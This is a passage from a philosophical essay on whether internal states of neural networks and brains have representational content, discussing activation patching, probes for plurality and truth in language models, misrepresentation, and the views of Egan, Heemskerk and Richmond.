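| Mismatch | Match | Yes | Wrong |
| Mismatch | Mismatch | No | Correct |

The output depends only on what we set h₁ and h₂ to. But whether the output is correct depends on whether h₁ and h₂ agree with the shapes, so we can't explain the network's success without mentioning what h₁ and h₂ represent. Yablo gives a similar example of someone who wins a game show by having correct beliefs about snack food. Explaining the win by listing the particular beliefs would be too specific, because the contestant would also have won with different questions, facts and beliefs, as long as the beliefs still matched the facts.

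Interventions on activations supply only part of the evidence for such an explanation. They show how the output depends on the state, but we also need to know where the inputs come from and which outputs count as correct. This extra information distinguishes the copy for shapes from the copy for tones. Yetman objects that success also depends on how a system uses a representation, as when somebody holds a map the wrong way round. The table allows for this because it assumes that the rest of the network works properly.

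Success also helps explain how a network got its weights. If training produced both copies, each has its weights partly because its h₁ and h₂ tended to agree with the shapes, in one copy, or the tones, in the other. If training continued, the copies could diverge. Suppose a camera fault makes some circles look like squares, but both copies still happen to receive the same codes. Only the copy for shapes would then make mistakes, so only its weights would have to change. Even if the objector attributes this change to the feedback rather than the content, the feedback was negative because the state misrepresented the shapes, so a full explanation of the new weights would have to mention content.

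This defence needs a standard of success. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) requires that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. Training arguably provides such a standard while a network is learning. Once the weights stop changing, a language model may have nothing that treats a wrong verb as a mistake. The training standard also differs slightly from ours, because the model learned to predict what people write, and people sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are".

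O'Brien likewise understands content through what it lets a creature do, which is respond selectively to particular things in its environment. But O'Brien wants the brain's internal properties to explain this ability, and so favours the unpopular idea that internal states represent things by resembling them. The loop of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B might represent the week this way. Resemblance can't settle every question about content, though, because a loop of seven points also resembles the seven repeating notes of a musical scale.

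### Plural, or ending in -s

In experiments on real networks, we often have to choose between contents that coincide in the data. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that separates "author" from "authors" and "key" from "keys", and that patching along it changes the verb. The state might represent that the subject is plural or that the subject ends in -s. We can test this with plural subjects that don't end in -s and singular subjects that do. The table shows which verb each hypothesis predicts when we patch the state from various subjects into a sentence about "the author".

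| Subject of the source sentence | Verb if the state represents "plural" | Verb if the state represents "ends in -s" |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Are | Are |
| Children | Are | Is |
| Bus | Is | Are |
| Teacher | Is | Is |

Only "children" and "bus" distinguish the hypotheses, so an experiment without such words would support both equally. Mixed results could mean that the direction carries both kinds of information, like the probes that responded to opinions of both service and food.

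Even if this test rules out "ends in -s", the state might still represent that the subject is grammatically plural or that it refers to more than one thing. "Scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is only one pair, and "furniture" takes a singular verb however many pieces there are, so testing these words would help to decide between the two. Each comparison rules out some contents, but we can usually think of another content that fits all the results so far.

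Yetman describes a case in which new inputs exposed such a coincidence. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using activations from the language model LLaMA. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. A probe that detected whether a statement's words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, would fail in this way, because it would also accept "Paris is not in France". Yetman adds that such a state still carries some information about truth, and that a system could use it to track truth. Similarly, cells in an early visual area respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain uses their signals to find objects.

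We can exclude some contents by considering what a system can detect. Philosophers use the invented word "grue" for things that are green if seen before a certain date and blue if seen after it. Until that date, a state that represents "green" and one that represents "grue" would respond to the same things. Heemskerk, following the philosopher Karen Neander, points out that detecting grue would require a clock, so a state in a system without a clock can't represent grue.

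Heemskerk also restricts content to what the rest of the system can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signal respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. A researcher could tell the colours apart by the firing rate, but the system couldn't, so the difference wouldn't help explain the system's behaviour. In an artificial network, we can test this directly by patching in the difference and checking whether later layers respond.

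### When a less tidy algorithm fits better

Two possible contents for a state can differ in whether they imply that the network has made a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that an algorithm describes almost perfectly. Suppose, for example, that a network solves the two-pairs task for letters but treats O and Q as the same letter. Given OQAA, it enters the state that normally indicates a match in the first pair, and it wrongly answers yes. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say in such cases that the network misrepresents the pair as matching, and that this helps explain the wrong answer. On this view, misrepresentation is one way a network can depart from the algorithm that gives its states their contents.

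However, a less tidy algorithm fits the network perfectly. The original algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the two letters are the same, and the less tidy one also sets it to 1 if one letter is O and the other is Q. The algorithms disagree on only two of the 676 ordered pairs of letters, OQ and QO. By Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, the network strictly implements the less tidy algorithm. Its state then represents "the same letter, or O and Q", which is true of O and Q, so the network hasn't misrepresented anything.

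Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Use and usability* for a brain area that responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If representing something only means carrying information about it, the area correctly represents "a face or something like a face". We can count its response to an outlet as a mistake only if we add an assumption, such as that the area's task is to identify people, or that later stages can read it only in a limited way that sometimes confuses faces with outlets.

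Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons to prefer the tidier algorithm. First, a larger system may tend to correct the network's answer as an error, so that the tidier algorithm serves as an ideal. Second, simpler algorithms may better predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, if the network stops confusing O and Q when we change the typeface, the tidier algorithm predicted its behavior better.

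But simplicity can also count against interpreting the state as an error. If the network also confuses E with F and C with G, a simple algorithm that compares the letters' appearance may fit better than one that compares their identity. We might then conclude that the state represents "these letters look alike", and so was correct about O and Q.

A wrong answer doesn't always involve misrepresentation. When the small network wrongly answers no for (200, 0, 1, 0), its first four units correctly indicate two mismatches, and the mistake occurs only when the next layer compares them.

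### Finding content or choosing a model

If we choose between algorithms partly according to our purposes, content may seem to depend on us. The philosopher Frances Egan defends such a view, which Heemskerk describes in order to reject. According to Egan, we can fully explain what a cognitive system does by describing the mathematical function it computes, how it computes it, and what its states normally correlate with in the environment. She calls content a "gloss" that makes the explanation easier to understand. This view fits our two copies well, because they compute the same function and we describe it as comparing shapes or tones depending on what interests us.

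Heemskerk's main counterexample is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face cells in macaques. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, half for shape and half for appearance, such as skin texture. They modelled each cell's response as a weighted sum of these numbers, with different weights for each cell. We also calculate λ from h and b as a weighted sum. All the cells therefore compute the same kind of function, but some respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that we need to mention these contents to explain what each kind of cell contributes to recognising faces.

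Someone who agrees with Egan could say that the cells have different numbers and so compute different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines those numbers, which reflect the features of faces that a cell responds to. This shows that the explanation has to mention the outside world, but Egan's account already includes facts about what a state normally correlates with. Heemskerk's stronger point is that a state correlates with countless things, most of which explain nothing, and that the limits on what the system can detect and decode determine which few matter. These limits don't depend on anyone's interests, although they may still leave several possible contents.

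Other philosophers question whether we can separate computation from content so neatly. Rescorla, in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, uses an interventionist theory to defend the causal relevance of content, and rejects the usual view that digital computation manipulates symbols by their form alone. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, suggests that computation and content may be more closely connected than Egan allows. If so, we may not be able to describe the whole computation first and then ask whether content adds anything.

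Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, asks what scientists gain by talking about representation. Somebody who found a computer on a beach might try to understand it by treating its electrical signals as 1s and 0s and its components as logic gates. The structure of logic would then serve as a model of the computer's causal structure. Richmond thinks neuroscientists use the environment in the same way, as a model of the brain. On this view, when we say an activation represents a plural subject, we are using the grammar of the sentence as a model of the network. The model is accurate if the network's states depend on one another as the grammatical properties do, and interventions are a good way to test whether they do. Richmond doesn't deny that states may also have a special property of representing things, but argues that we needn't settle this to understand how such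 explanations work.

On Richmond's account, calling something a misrepresentation means that it departs from the causal structure that mainly interests us, much as a mineralogist calls a crystal imperfect if it doesn't fit the ideal form. We could ignore the network's confusion of O and Q if we wanted to know how it usually compares letters, or we could study the confusion for clues about how the comparison works. The account doesn't require us to decide whether the network was really mistaken.

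It doesn't follow that we can assign any content we like. Richmond discusses hippocampal cells whose activity correlates with both a mouse's location and the direction it intends to turn. The activity correlates with the intended direction only because mice tend to move to one side before turning, so location provides the better model. A realist, who thinks that the cells really represent one or the other, could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Realists and their opponents could likewise agree on what patching from "children" and "bus" shows about "plural" and "ends in -s". They would still disagree about our two copies. A realist can say that one represents shapes and the other tones, regardless of what anyone wants to explain, while for Richmond the choice depends on which ability we are trying to understand.
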